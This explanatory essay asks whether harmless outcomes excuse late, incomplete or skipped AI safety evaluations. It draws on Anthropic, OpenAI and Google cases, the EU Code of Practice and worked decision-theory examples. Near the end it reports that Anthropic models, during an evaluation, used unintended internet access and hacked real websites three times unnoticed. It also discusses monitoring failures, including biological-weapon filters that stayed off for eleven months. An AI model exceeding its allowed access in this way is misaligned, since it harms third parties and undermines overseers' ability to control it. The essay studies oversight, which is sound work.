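# Whether safe outcomes excuse skipped or late AI safety procedures

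## What AI safety frameworks require and how a step can be missed without harm

An AI safety framework is a policy in which a company that builds advanced AI models states which dangers it tests for, when it tests, and what it will do about the results. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first company to publish such a framework, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The policy is voluntary, and the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), leaves legal requirements such as those of California's SB 53 to separate documents.

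Much of a company's AI safety framework consists of steps with dates or triggers attached. The company can miss these steps in small ways without causing harm, for example by finishing a test a few days late, or leaving out part of it, on a model that turns out to be harmless. Developers, their defenders and their critics disagree about whether the harmless outcome excuses the lapse.

### The parts of a framework, in the order they operate

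A framework starts from a threat, a specific way a model could help cause a catastrophe. The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes a threat by who is acting, the route they take, the ability they currently lack, and the harm that results. One example is a person with an undergraduate science degree who wants to make a biological weapon but lacks the expertise.

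The company uses the threat to set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Anthropic's 2024 policy had two. A model would cross the weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and to use them. It would cross the research threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or if it dramatically sped up the scaling of AI systems. Anthropic also set a checkpoint below the research threshold, which was the ability to do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software engineering tasks unaided. If a model could not do those tasks, the company would assume it had not crossed the research threshold either.

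An evaluation, run by the developer or an outsider, tests whether a model has a dangerous ability or tendency. Under the 2024 policy, Anthropic did not run the full set of evaluations on every model. Staff first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through the full set. That meant either a fourfold rise in effective compute, a measure that combines the computation spent on training with improvements in algorithms, or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and similar enhancements. Anthropic used six months as a stand-in because it had no metric for how much such work adds to a model's abilities.

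The full assessment covered the model's possible future abilities as well as its present ones. Anthropic had to show that, barring surprising advances, the model was unlikely to reach a threshold even with enhancements that a moderately resourced group could make. It considered these enhancements because someone might steal the model, or modify it through the company's own fine-tuning products, in the months after the test. Test results therefore become outdated, which is much of the reason for putting evaluations on a schedule.

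Anthropic then decided which safeguards to apply. If it could show that a model was far enough below the thresholds, it kept its baseline protections, called ASL-2 (for "AI Safety Level"). Otherwise, it had to act as though the model had crossed a threshold and move up to ASL-3. That level required defences that hold up against persistent attempts at misuse, and security strong enough to stop non-state attackers from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. The company therefore bore the burden of proof, and an inconclusive result counted as a reason for more protection.

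The people who make this decision work for the company that developed the model. In the online discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, one critic objected that a chief executive has a huge incentive to deploy. Another participant replied that, as they understood it, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy only approve or reject a report that must already argue that the model is below the threshold. On that reading, the executive has a narrower role, but the approval still happens inside the company.

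Finally, the developer publishes what it found. A system card, which some developers call a model card, is released with a model and reports the model's evaluations and safeguards. Since February 2026, Anthropic's framework has also required a Risk Report, a periodic assessment of the risks of all the company's models in use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes a chapter on misaligned models, which have goals or tendencies their makers did not intend. The chapter sets out a threat model, presents an argument in eight numbered claims, and ends with an overall assessment of risk. One of the claims is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. GovAI welcomed these reports as an aid to transparency but noted that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

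### Procedural and substantive breaches

A company commits a procedural breach when it fails to carry out, finish on time, document or publish a step that its framework requires, such as by finishing an evaluation three days late. It commits a substantive breach, which is more serious, when it runs or releases a model more dangerous than its safeguards are meant to cover. Anthropic's core promise in the 2024 policy was not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. It would have broken that promise if it had released, with only ASL-2 protections, a model that could guide a science graduate through making a nerve agent.

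A developer may break a rule without endangering anyone by testing a weak model late. It may also run every test on schedule and still release a model it should have held back, because its methods were not good enough to reveal the model's dangerous ability.

Procedural breaches themselves come in four forms, and they differ in who goes without which information:

- **Skipped.** The company never performs the step. It trains a model well past the point that calls for a new assessment, for instance, and relies on the old one. Nobody learns what the test would have found.
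- **Late.** The company performs the step after the deadline. Between the deadline and the result, it is relying on a finding that its own framework treats as out of date.
- **Incomplete.** The test happens on time but lacks a required part, such as a serious effort to get the model to perform at its best. The company has a result, and the result may be too reassuring.
- **Done but published late.** The company knows the answer and outsiders do not. Anthropic's current policy, for example, gives it 30 days to publish an analysis once it determines that a model in internal use could pose certain risks well beyond those of any model it has publicly analysed. If staff finished the analysis on day 10 and the company released it on day 45, its own decisions could have been sound throughout, while the public would have waited 15 days too long.

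### Anthropic's late evaluations of 2024

On October 15, 2024, Anthropic replaced the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy with the second. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company also reported that the first review of its compliance with the old rules had found a few cases in which it had not met "the full letter" of them.

Those rules date from the first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in which the company compared part of the exercise to "building the airplane while flying it" because it would have to act on some provisions before it could specify others. The policy was fairly definite about timing, however. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical post about the 2024 changes, quotes the requirement that Anthropic evaluate its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and every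 three months to monitor fine-tuning.

The old policy also mentioned a sixfold scaling buffer, a safety margin. A safety margin is the distance in time or capability that a framework leaves between its last test and the point of danger. If an evaluation shows that a model would need six times its effective compute to reach a threshold, the company can scale the model up fourfold before the next test and still be short of the threshold by a factor of 1.5 (six divided by four). The three-month limit accounted for improvements from fine-tuning, which a measure of compute may miss.

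Anthropic (2026) keeps a running page of updates to the policy, and the entry for that day in October 2024 lists four shortfalls. In the best known, the company finished its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month interval had run out, an overrun of about 3 per cent. Anthropic said that its teams had used the time to refine their capability elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's best performance, and that the evaluations were better for it. A commenter on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* presumed, plausibly, that the lapse came from the drafting of the rule. The rule seemed to count from the completion of one round to the completion of the next, which is awkward when a company does not know in advance how long a round will take.

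Anthropic had also changed the tasks in its test of autonomy. The old policy specified placeholder tasks, but the company used others that it believed better measured whether a model could do work that takes an expert two to eight hours. On one reading of an ambiguous passage, changing the tasks also required updating the policy text, which Anthropic had not done. If that reading is right, the company ran the test but skipped the step of documenting the change.

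The remaining two shortfalls concern what the tests could show. Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which the tester has the model write out its reasoning before it answers, and best-of-N, in which the tester samples several answers and keeps the best. Such omissions can matter a good deal. In a hypothetical case where a model solves a task in 10 per cent of independent attempts and the tester can recognise a correct answer, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Anthropic, however, judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low. It had recorded the limitations in an internal report and said it was now tracking such gaps systematically.

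In one domain, Anthropic also had not explicitly designed its evaluations to establish the sixfold buffer. It explained that its techniques could not give confident predictions of this kind, so it had relied on empirical observations and rough forecasts. It thought the risk was minimal for now, while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but conceded that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. This item appears only in the longer list, while the announcement mentions just the three days, the placeholder tasks and the elicitation gaps.

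Anthropic concluded that in all cases the shortfalls "posed minimal risk to the safety of our models". It argued in the announcement that the extra days had gone into improving the evaluations, that the substitute tasks were more accurate than the placeholders, and that its methodology still showed the models to be sufficiently far from the thresholds. This is a fairly persuasive defence of a three-day delay, but a weaker one for the elicitation gaps and the missing buffer, because those were defects in the methodology that was supposed to show the distance. Neither account gives a figure for how far the models were from the thresholds, so an outsider could not check whether the distance was large enough to make up for the defects.

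Anthropic concluded that its policy needed more flexibility and that it needed to track its own compliance better. The new policy lengthened the interval from three months to six. Anthropic said the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. The same evaluations would have been almost three months early under the new interval. The policy also replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's abilities. Anthropic said it had also resolved the ambiguities about the interval and the placeholder tasks.

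Some readers thought the revision had loosened the rule. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objects that Anthropic committed only to check "routinely" whether six months had passed, when it could have promised a full assessment at least every six months. The commenter who had explained the three-day lapse was more forgiving, and thought the change was meant to specify when evaluations start, which a company can control, rather than when they end.

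Anthropic replaced that policy with a complete rewrite in February 2026. The current version, in force since July 8, 2026, requires a Risk Report every three to six months and, about once a year, a third-party review of whether Anthropic kept to its main procedural commitments. Anthropic specifies that this review will cover procedural compliance and not "substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could find a breach in a year when nothing went wrong.

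### The dispute

Defenders of a lapse like the three-day delay say that if a missed step caused no harm, or added very little danger, it calls for at most a correction to the rules or the record-keeping. Critics answer that the step was meant to assess the danger beforehand, and that a company cannot excuse not checking by pointing to what it learned afterwards.

Defenders of a company that missed a step can make three claims. The no-harm defence is that nothing bad happened. The no-difference defence is that the result of the step would not have changed the company's decision. The low-risk defence is that missing the step added little risk at the time.

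## The case that a safe outcome excuses a missed step

Only the no-harm defence depends on how things turned out. Suppose a company releases a model without running a required test of whether it can help users build biological weapons, and a year passes without an attack. The company can point to the lack of attacks, but it could not have done so on the day of release. It would also lose the defence if a user built a weapon, although its conduct would have been the same.

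The no-difference defence holds that the missed test would not have changed the decision it was meant to inform. For example, a developer might have fully tested a stronger model a month earlier and found it well short of the threshold. Any result it could reasonably expect from the weaker model would then have led to the same release with the same safeguards. Staff could have written this argument down before the release, and an outsider could check it without knowing what happened afterwards. A test also makes no difference if managers intend to release the model whatever the result, but that is not an acceptable excuse. The developer therefore has to show that its other evidence was already strong enough to settle the release decision.

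A developer using the low-risk defence can concede that the test might have changed the decision, so long as the chance of serious harm from missing it was small. For a late test, the estimate is fairly simple. If a company puts the chance of a model crossing a threshold during a 90-day interval at 1 in 200, spread evenly, then a three-day overrun at the same rate adds a chance of about 1 in 6,000 (0.005 × 3/90). This result depends on the 1 in 200 figure, which needs a basis such as earlier tests or the pace of recent improvement. A company that never runs the test cannot rely on the overrun being short, because the period without a result keeps growing.

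The strongest case for excusing a lapse combines the second and third defences. The developer uses records made before the release to show that the missing result was unlikely to change anything and that going without it added little danger. The harmless outcome is consistent with the developer's estimate but is only a minor part of the argument.

### What developers actually claim

Developers seldom argue that good luck excuses them. Anthropic used a low-risk defence when it said that its late evaluations in 2024 posed minimal risk. After Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a spokesperson said in April 2025 that the company had run its evaluations before the release and that a report was "forthcoming", but a week later Google had still not published a model card (Fortune, 2025). This is a no-difference defence of late publication, because if the people who approved the release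 had the results, the missing document did not affect their decision. It answers the charge that Google released the model without knowing the results, but it does not help outsiders who wanted to check them.

Other developers deny that their rules required the step. Brittney Gallagher describes two such replies in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, which tracks changes to and violations of these policies. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 with a "High" rating for cybersecurity. Gallagher thinks OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment at that rating. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that also showed long-range autonomy. xAI's framework barred the deployment of any model that lied more than half the time on the MASK benchmark.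 xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent, and said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Both replies are about the scope of a rule, so they would be no stronger or weaker if the models had caused harm.

### Reasons to tolerate a missed step

A company can sometimes achieve the purpose of a safety procedure by other means. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) accepts this in several places. Its safety and security chapter lists Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake as working group chairs. The Code is a voluntary set of commitments that companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the benefit of signing as a "presumption of conformity", although the Code cautions that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

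Companies that sign the Code are to interpret every commitment in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models. If a company can demonstrate equal or better safety by more efficient means, the Code treats this as an advance that others might adopt. The security rules, for example, let a company depart from many of the listed measures if it uses alternatives that achieve the same objectives. The company must justify the substitution in its report to the EU's AI Office.

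Reading a rule by its purpose can also make the rule more demanding. Gallagher objects to xAI's approach because the danger of losing control over a model is arguably greater when the model acts as a coding agent. A developer that cites a rule's purpose to justify dropping a test should also accept an extra test when that purpose requires one.

Repeating evaluations also takes staff time. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, including the time to design, adapt, debug, run and analyse them. A quarter has about 65 working days, so a team that repeated the full process every three months would spend nearly a third of its time on it. If the new model is no more capable than the last one, the team might do more for safety by improving its methods or preparing for a stronger model. Under the Code, scrutiny should be in proportion to the risk, and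 companies don't have to duplicate assessments that are still appropriate. This argument is much weaker when the company uses the saved time to launch sooner.

Early rules are also often badly drafted. GovAI recounts that Anthropic came to see its detailed requirements for far-off capability levels as too rigid. Anthropic also argued that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Other rules go out of date. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, points out that companies developed most of their frameworks in about 2023, before they could greatly improve a model's performance by giving it more computation for each answer. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes him in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. Brown suggests measuring what a model can do when someone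 spends, say, $1,000 on computation. A company could pass every scheduled test at ordinary settings without learning what its model can do with that much computation.

However, bad drafting is a better reason to amend a rule than to ignore it. GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund would rather a company be honest about its constraints than have commitments it won't follow in practice, but they mean that the company should change its policy openly and publish its reasons. A company that discovers the defect only after missing the step has a weaker excuse.

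The last argument is that punishing harmless lapses discourages companies from disclosing them. The public learned of Anthropic's shortfalls in 2024 because Anthropic listed them. A company that expects heavy punishment for a three-day delay has some reason not to disclose the next one. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, made a related complaint about Google in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. He thought companies had bad incentives if those that disclosed risks faced scrutiny while those that did nothing got "a free pass".

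The Code gives this argument some support. A company reviewing its own framework must list every failure to follow it, with reasons, and plan how to fix anything that might lead to another. The Code also states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this covers incidents rather than missed tests, so it supports the argument only by analogy. It would at most justify leniency towards a company that reports its own lapse, not one whose lapse somebody else discovers.

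### Waivers for models no riskier than earlier ones

Some frameworks let a developer argue in advance that a test is unnecessary, and the Code sets out in detail what evidence the developer needs.

The company starts with a safe reference model. This must either have been on the market before the Code's publication or have gone through a full risk assessment, in which the company found the risks acceptable and sent its report to the AI Office. The company must also have good knowledge of the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, and no other reasonable grounds to think it unsafe. It may then treat another model as "similarly safe or safer" with regard to a particular risk on three conditions:

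- The company has gone through the process of identifying risks and foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, which are quick standard tests. The company may disregard negligible errors and minor gains in ability that do not materially increase the risk.
- The company knows of no difference between the models that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially, and has no other grounds to believe that the risk has risen.

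The company must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and missing information, and it must justify the comparison in its report. If the reference model later loses its safe status, the company has six months to find another one or do all the work it skipped.

If a model has this status for a risk, the company need not bring in independent evaluators for that risk. If it has the status for every risk the company has identified, the company can also stop updating its report every six months. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos gives the example of a developer that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku (Anthropic's names for its larger and smaller models) at the same time. If the developer can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has very little left to do for them.

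The Code also allows some lateness. A company may deliver its report up to 15 business days after a model goes on the market if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. But it must send an interim report without delay, and that report must already explain why the company judged the risks acceptable.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) sets a looser test. Under it, the company assesses a new frontier model at its first external release. It assesses later versions only if they have meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, which it checks for with automated benchmarks and other capability tests. It doesn't have to repeat a step if an earlier assessment is still appropriate.

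Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, no longer requires a new assessment of a later version solely because of a large gain in ability. Google must also believe that the gain could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. Staff may run lightweight versions of the danger tests to find out, but the added condition leaves more to Google's judgement. Google may also skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, for example to a few trusted testers, if the responsible internal body accepts the remaining risk. One commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found that the new version made it clearer when and how Google reassesses its models.

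### OpenAI's compressed testing of GPT-4o

GPT-4o, which launched in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new safety framework. That July, the Washington Post, in a report reprinted by the Sun Journal, cited three people familiar with what happened. Some members of the safety team felt pressured to speed through the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. Testers fitted the evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from employees. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said.

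A representative of the team responsible for the tests, however, said that a week had been enough to complete them, although he acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed". The team had started dry runs a few weeks before the launch and had arranged for human evaluators in different cities to be ready, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also warned the Safety Advisory Group, the board that reviews the results, that there would be little time to analyse them. In April, the representative had agreed with OpenAI's leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that the company "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features while it continued its safety work.

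Both maintained that OpenAI had done what it was supposed to do, and neither argued that GPT-4o had turned out to be harmless. The Post does not identify a test that OpenAI left out, so if the company broke its rules, the breach was closer to an incomplete step than a skipped one.

The dry runs make the single week look more reasonable, though the representative did not say they were why a week was enough. The Code's figure of 20 business days is a useful comparison, though it came a year later and did not bind OpenAI in 2024. The 20 days include preparation, some of which OpenAI's team could do before it had the final model. The team could not analyze the final results in advance, and the advisers had little time for that analysis.

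The fallback plan is more important to the defence because it meant that a bad test result could have changed which version the public received, even if OpenAI would have launched regardless, as the early party invitations suggest. The earlier version also gave OpenAI some evidence from outside the rushed week, and many employees expected the final model to pass. How much this supports the defence depends on how the earlier version had scored and how far the final one differed from it, and the Post reports neither. The plan could not help with a danger that the testers missed for lack of time. OpenAI did not regard the episode as a model for the future. The representative recalled the team's conclusion as "Let's not do it again," and Held promised more time for the process.

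### Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think update

On February 12, 2026, Google released an update to Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode in which its AI reasons more extensively before answering. The update scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro, the subject of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), had scored 31.1 per cent. Mowshowitz criticised Google for publishing no safety results with the update. Google had handled the first version of Deep Think more cautiously: when it launched Gemini 3 Pro, it was still testing Deep Think for safety before a full release, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reported.

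The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations therefore applied. In a second reply, the spokesperson added that Google had done further evaluations, which "confirm that the model was safe to launch". As Mowshowitz understood Google's corrected position, its framework did not require new tests, but Google had run some anyway and would share them soon.

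The first reply amounts to claiming a waiver, and the evidence for it was poor. The framework at the time called for a new assessment after a material increase in performance, and the update scored more than twice as high as Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2. Google's framework uses general benchmarks to decide whether a danger assessment is due, although ARC-AGI-2 does not itself measure danger. The reply may also have been about the wrong model. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later, and Mowshowitz concluded that the updated Deep Think had been a configuration of that model. Gallagher thinks so too, and *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* (Swagath, 2026) also describes the two as sharing a technical foundation.

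The second reply has stronger support. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a full evaluation that focused on Deep Think mode. The model stayed below Google's alert thresholds for weapons, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment. Google sets these thresholds below its capability thresholds to give early warning. The model reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, as Gemini 3 Pro had, but not the capability threshold. In that domain, Deep Think performed considerably worse than the ordinary mode once Google accounted for the computation used. On a set of AI research tasks, the average score relative to a human baseline rose from 1.04 to 1.27, still below the alert threshold. So a very large gain in abstract reasoning came with much smaller changes in the abilities the framework covers.

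The card does not give a date for these tests, and the spokesperson's phrase could apply whether Google ran them before or after the February 12 launch. If Google ran them before, it knew what it was releasing, and its lapse was publishing the results about a week late. If it ran them afterwards, it launched based on an assessment of a weaker model and learned later that the new one was acceptable.

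Brown made a broader defence of Google when people still believed the update ran on Gemini 3 Pro. He argued that anyone willing to spend enough on computation could already build a system around existing models that went far beyond Deep Think. If companies' tests accounted for such spending, releasing Deep Think would probably make little difference to safety. Mowshowitz replied that if outsiders could already match Google's method, Google should have used it when testing Gemini 3 Pro, and if they could not, the method needed its own tests. He also thought that packaging an expensive technique for ordinary users added some risk, because part of the difficulty is working out how to spend the money well. Brown's argument no longer applied once it emerged that Deep Think probably ran on a newer model.

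### Where the evidence has to come from

A developer that skips a test of whether its model can help someone make biological weapons cannot defend itself by saying that the model was unable to help, because the test was its way of finding out. It needs evidence from another source, such as a full assessment of an equally capable model, a quick benchmark run on the new one, or an outsider's results. The evidence has to concern the same danger. A good result on cyberattacks, for example, does not justify skipping a test on pathogens, which is why the Code makes its comparisons one risk at a time.

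The developer also needs to have had the evidence when it decided to release the model. If it runs the test late and finds nothing alarming, it learns that the model was probably safe and can use that result when assessing the next one, but it hasn't shown that it had good grounds for releasing the model when it did.

Such evidence is easiest to find for a smaller or weaker version of a model the company has already tested, and hardest for its most capable model yet, because the company has no equally capable earlier model to compare it with. Quick benchmarks can show that the new model is stronger, but not whether it has become dangerous. The company relies mainly on the full evaluation to find that out, so if it skips the evaluation, it has little evidence that the risk was low.

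## The case that a missed step is a failure whatever happens next

A developer tests a model before releasing it so that a bad result can still change the release, and repeats the tests on a schedule so that the model never gets far ahead of the last check. People who regard a missed step as a failure in itself argue from these two purposes. A company that tests a model only after releasing it has made its decision with less evidence and a smaller safety margin, even if the results turn out to be reassuring.

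On this view, a missed step is always a failure, but its size depends on how much evidence and safety margin the company gave up. Both can be roughly quantified.

### What a test is worth before a release

Decision theorists define a test's value of information as how much it lowers expected loss by changing decisions. The expected loss of a decision is the sum of its possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. The test's value is the expected loss of the best decision available without the result, minus the expected loss of waiting for the result and acting on it. A test that could not change any decision has a value of zero.

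In an example with invented numbers, a company thinks a new model has a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous. Its test catches 80 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones. Releasing a dangerous model without extra safeguards costs 1,000 units on average, counting the harm to everyone. The safeguards cost 30 units and, for simplicity, remove the danger completely.

Without the test, the company can add the safeguards anyway, at a cost of 30, or release the model without them, at an average cost of 20 (2 per cent of 1,000). The company releases the model without the safeguards because that is cheaper.

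Now suppose the company tests first, and does so for 1,000 models like this one. Twenty are dangerous, and the test catches 16 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 safe models. The company puts safeguards on all 114 flagged models, which costs 3,420. It releases the four dangerous models that the test missed, which costs 4,000. The total is 7,420, or 7.42 per model. The test is therefore worth 12.58 per model (20 minus 7.42), before subtracting the price of running it.

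It makes sense to act on the flags even though most are false alarms. A flagged model has a 14 per cent chance of being dangerous (16 in 114), so releasing it without safeguards would cost 140 on average, far more than 30. A model that passes has about a 0.5 per cent chance of being dangerous, and releasing it without safeguards would cost about 4.5 on average, so the company is right to do so.

If the company always skips the test, at least 98 in 100 of its releases will end harmlessly, because 98 in 100 of the models are safe and people may never misuse some of the dangerous ones. After each harmless release, the company could truthfully say that nothing bad had happened. But by skipping the test, it would have accepted an average loss of 20 per release instead of 7.42.

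The test is also worth less if its result comes late. Suppose the company releases each model first and gets the result when half of the harm from a dangerous model has happened. Adding safeguards to the flagged models then prevents only 500 units of harm from each of the 16 dangerous ones. The average cost rises to 15.42, and the value of the test falls to 4.58. Once about 79 per cent of the harm has happened, the result is worth nothing for that model, because the harm still to come from a flagged model is on average less than the cost of the safeguards.

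| Invented case | Average cost without the test | Average cost with the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% chance of danger, result before release | 20 | 7.42 | 12.58 |
| 2% chance of danger, result after half the harm | 20 | 15.42 | 4.58 |
| 0.1% chance of danger, result before release | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The no-difference defence succeeds in the last row. If the chance of danger is only 0.1 per cent, a flagged model still has less than a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous. The average loss from releasing it is about 8, so the company would be right to release it despite the flag. It would also release a model that passed, so the result can't change the decision and the company loses nothing by skipping the test.

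With these numbers, the test can change the decision only when the chance of danger is between roughly 0.4 and 12 per cent. Above 12 per cent, the company should keep the safeguards on even if the model passes. So a developer that skipped a test but applied the full safeguards anyway also has a good no-difference defence, arguably a better one, because it doesn't depend on the model being safe.

### Who supplies the numbers

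The dispute is then about the starting estimate. A developer that has skipped a test will tend to say the chance of danger was nearer 0.1 per cent, and its critics will say it was nearer 2 per cent. If the developer can't choose between the figures and gives them equal weight, it should act on the average, 1.05 per cent. At that average, the test is worth about 5.2, so the developer needs good evidence for the low figure before it can claim the test was worthless.

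The company and the public may also value the same test differently. The loss of 1,000 in the example includes harm to people outside the company. If the company expected to bear only a tenth of it, its average loss from a flagged model would be 14, less than the 30 it would spend on safeguards, so it would release the model whatever the result. That does not excuse skipping the test, because a developer that publishes a safety framework has promised to take account of the other nine-tenths of the loss.

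The example also leaves out a test's value for later decisions. A company that tests a weak model this quarter learns how fast its models are improving and gets a baseline for the next one, and outsiders can use the result too. A test with no value for the present release may therefore still be worth running, though this is a reason to run it reasonably soon rather than before that launch. A developer that runs such a test a month late loses much less than one that never runs it.

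### Finding out afterwards

Anthropic disclosed a long delay of this kind in its Risk Report of August 2026. The Russian technology site iXBT described it in *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026). From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with making biological weapons did not work on the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback on its models. Classifiers are automated filters that screen what users ask and what models answer. About 50,000 vetted contractors held 133 million conversations on the platforms in that time. An internal setting, meant only for Anthropic's staff, had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so none of this traffic reached the company's monitoring systems.

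After finding the fault, Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, review all the conversations from the affected period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as suspicious, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 62 received a close reading. Anthropic found no clear malicious use.

The same reasoning about late evidence applies here, although this was a broken safeguard rather than a missed test. The search was well worth doing because it could have exposed a contractor who was still collecting dangerous information, and because it gave Anthropic a reason to look for similar faults. But it could not have stopped anyone during the eleven months. In the invented example, if a dangerous model does its harm evenly over a year, a result after eleven months comes too late to be worth acting on for that model.

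Although the outcome was harmless, Anthropic said the discovery made it think other undiscovered problems were more likely. The late finding also undermined Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which was published while the filters were still off and did not consider the feedback platforms as a source of risk. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the later document, Anthropic retroactively raised its risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". For six months, readers of the February report therefore had a somewhat more favourable rating than the facts supported.

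Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, raises a similar case in reply to Anthropic's argument that its monitoring would reveal a badly misbehaving model. During one evaluation, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI led it to do a large-scale review of its old records. Mowshowitz asks whether the company would notice something worse in time. This matters to anyone who would excuse a missed check because no problem came to light, since a company may see no problems because it isn't looking.

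### How a delay uses up the safety margin

Anthropic's three-day overrun in 2024 was about 3 per cent of the interval, but how much of the safety margin it used depends on how fast the models were improving.

One widely used measure of AI improvement is the time horizon, which is estimated by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR used to estimate that time horizons doubled every seven months. It noted that they might have started doubling every three to five months in 2024, but only six data points supported the faster estimate.

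An ability that doubles every four months grows by a factor of 2 to the power *t*/4 over a delay of *t* months. The table shows this growth for three delays, with the older estimate alongside. The longest delay is how long Anthropic's filters were off.

| Delay | Growth if the ability doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1% | 2% |
| 30 days | 10% | 19% |
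| 11 months | to 3 times its starting level | to 6.7 times its starting level |

Suppose a company schedules its tests so that, on the day a new one is due, the model's measured ability could still grow by half before becoming dangerous. If ability doubles every four months, that margin lasts 71 days. A test that is three days late uses about 4 per cent of the margin, and one that is 30 days late uses about 42 per cent. This supports Anthropic's view that three days was a small matter, provided that the margin existed in the first place, but it does not support the same tolerance for a delay of a month or more.

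The pace of progress can also change after a company has set its testing intervals. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* covers an investigation that METR published in November 2026. METR estimated that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. At that speed, a company that met every deadline on a six-month schedule would let its models improve as much between tests as they used to in about eleven months. Each day of delay would also add almost twice as much untested improvement as before.

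None of these figures measures risk. METR's time horizons mostly concern software tasks, and a model whose horizon has doubled is not twice as likely to help someone make a biological weapon. Risk may hardly change as a model improves for a long time, then rise steeply once the model can do the last difficult step in a dangerous process. Growth of 2 per cent could matter a great deal if the model is just short of that point, even though the same growth would be harmless far below it. The growth figures are therefore useful only if the company also says how far the model is from that point. A company that doesn't know has even more reason to test on time.

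Small overruns can also add up unnoticed. Suppose a company finishes one round three days late, treats the longer interval as normal, and then overruns by another three days each round. After ten rounds the interval is a month longer, and the models improve by an extra 19 per cent between tests, although no single round added more than 2 per cent. The company can avoid this by returning to the original dates each time, which is a good reason to record even a trivial delay.

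Different weaknesses in the same round also use up the same margin. If the company with room for its model's ability to grow by half tests 30 days late, the ability has already grown by 19 per cent. If its testers also fail to get the model's best performance and understate the ability by a fifth, the true figure is 1.25 times the measured one. Together the two errors multiply to 1.49, almost the whole margin. A company that compared each error separately with the full margin might call both modest.

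### METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports

A company can also finish an assessment and reach the right answer without having good enough grounds for it. METR took roughly that view of the section on automated R&D in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. That section dealt with the danger that AI models could take over scientific research, including research on AI. Anthropic concluded that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field.

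METR gave its updated verdict in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk was very low but considered the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish this.

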